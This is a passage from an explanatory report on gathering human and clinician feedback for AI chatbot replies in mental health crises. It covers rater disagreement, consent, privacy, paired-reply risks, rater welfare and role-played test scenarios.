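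Hiring clinicians costs more and may not produce a clear standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized culture, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

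Experts can agree more when given a different task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues asked clinicians to classify how chatbots handled suicide risk in simulated conversations, using categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, but the most common disagreement was between those two opposite categories.

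### Collecting feedback from people in distress

Someone who feels hopeless is in a poor position to give informed consent. A company can ask for permission in advance, when the person is calm, but people cannot foresee what they will later write. It should therefore ask again after the crisis, before anyone reads the conversation, and make refusing as easy as agreeing. Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone who was at risk and gave them a list of support services. This protects people, but it also means that the ratings come from those who have recovered enough to take part.

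The memory study protected privacy by leaving full conversation histories in participants' own accounts and telling them not to include sensitive information. A study of bereavement cannot give that instruction, because the sensitive information is its subject. Removing names and places helps, but a rare illness or an unusual family quarrel can still identify someone, and cutting those details removes context that raters need. The conversation may also include relatives who have not consented to the study.

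Showing two replies also carries a risk, because one may be worse than the other. That risk is acceptable for a recipe. In a crisis, a company should show only replies that clinicians consider safe, and should display crisis resources separately so that the user sees them whichever reply they pick. It cannot ethically show a reply it believes is harmful just to find out whether users like it. Being asked to compare two replies could also seem cold to someone who has just mentioned suicide. Asking a few days later avoids this, but it doesn't capture the person's judgment at the time.

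People who stand in for users also need protection. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists read social media posts about suicide, and they could pause or stop a session at any time. One of them read all 516 posts. Crowdworkers paid per item lose money whenever they stop, so a company that offers them the same freedom should pay them for their time. Role-players who spend hours as a suicidal character may need limits on repeated roles and someone to talk to afterward. Raters who have experienced the problem themselves may have more painful memories to relive, and distress could also affect which replies they choose.

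Role-play is the only acceptable method for some questions, because nobody should expose a suicidal teenager to an untested chatbot to see what it does. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescents' mental health, involved 12 clinicians with 2 to 26 years of experience, seven of whom were chosen partly for how well they drafted and reviewed scenarios in a paid trial. The crisis-support test *DistressBench* (2026) also uses simulations written by experts, and lists the lack of live crisis chats as a limitation. Once a system has passed a role-played test and is in use, its developer can audit conversations that users have agreed to share, as the makers of Ash did, without asking anyone in a crisis to compare replies.
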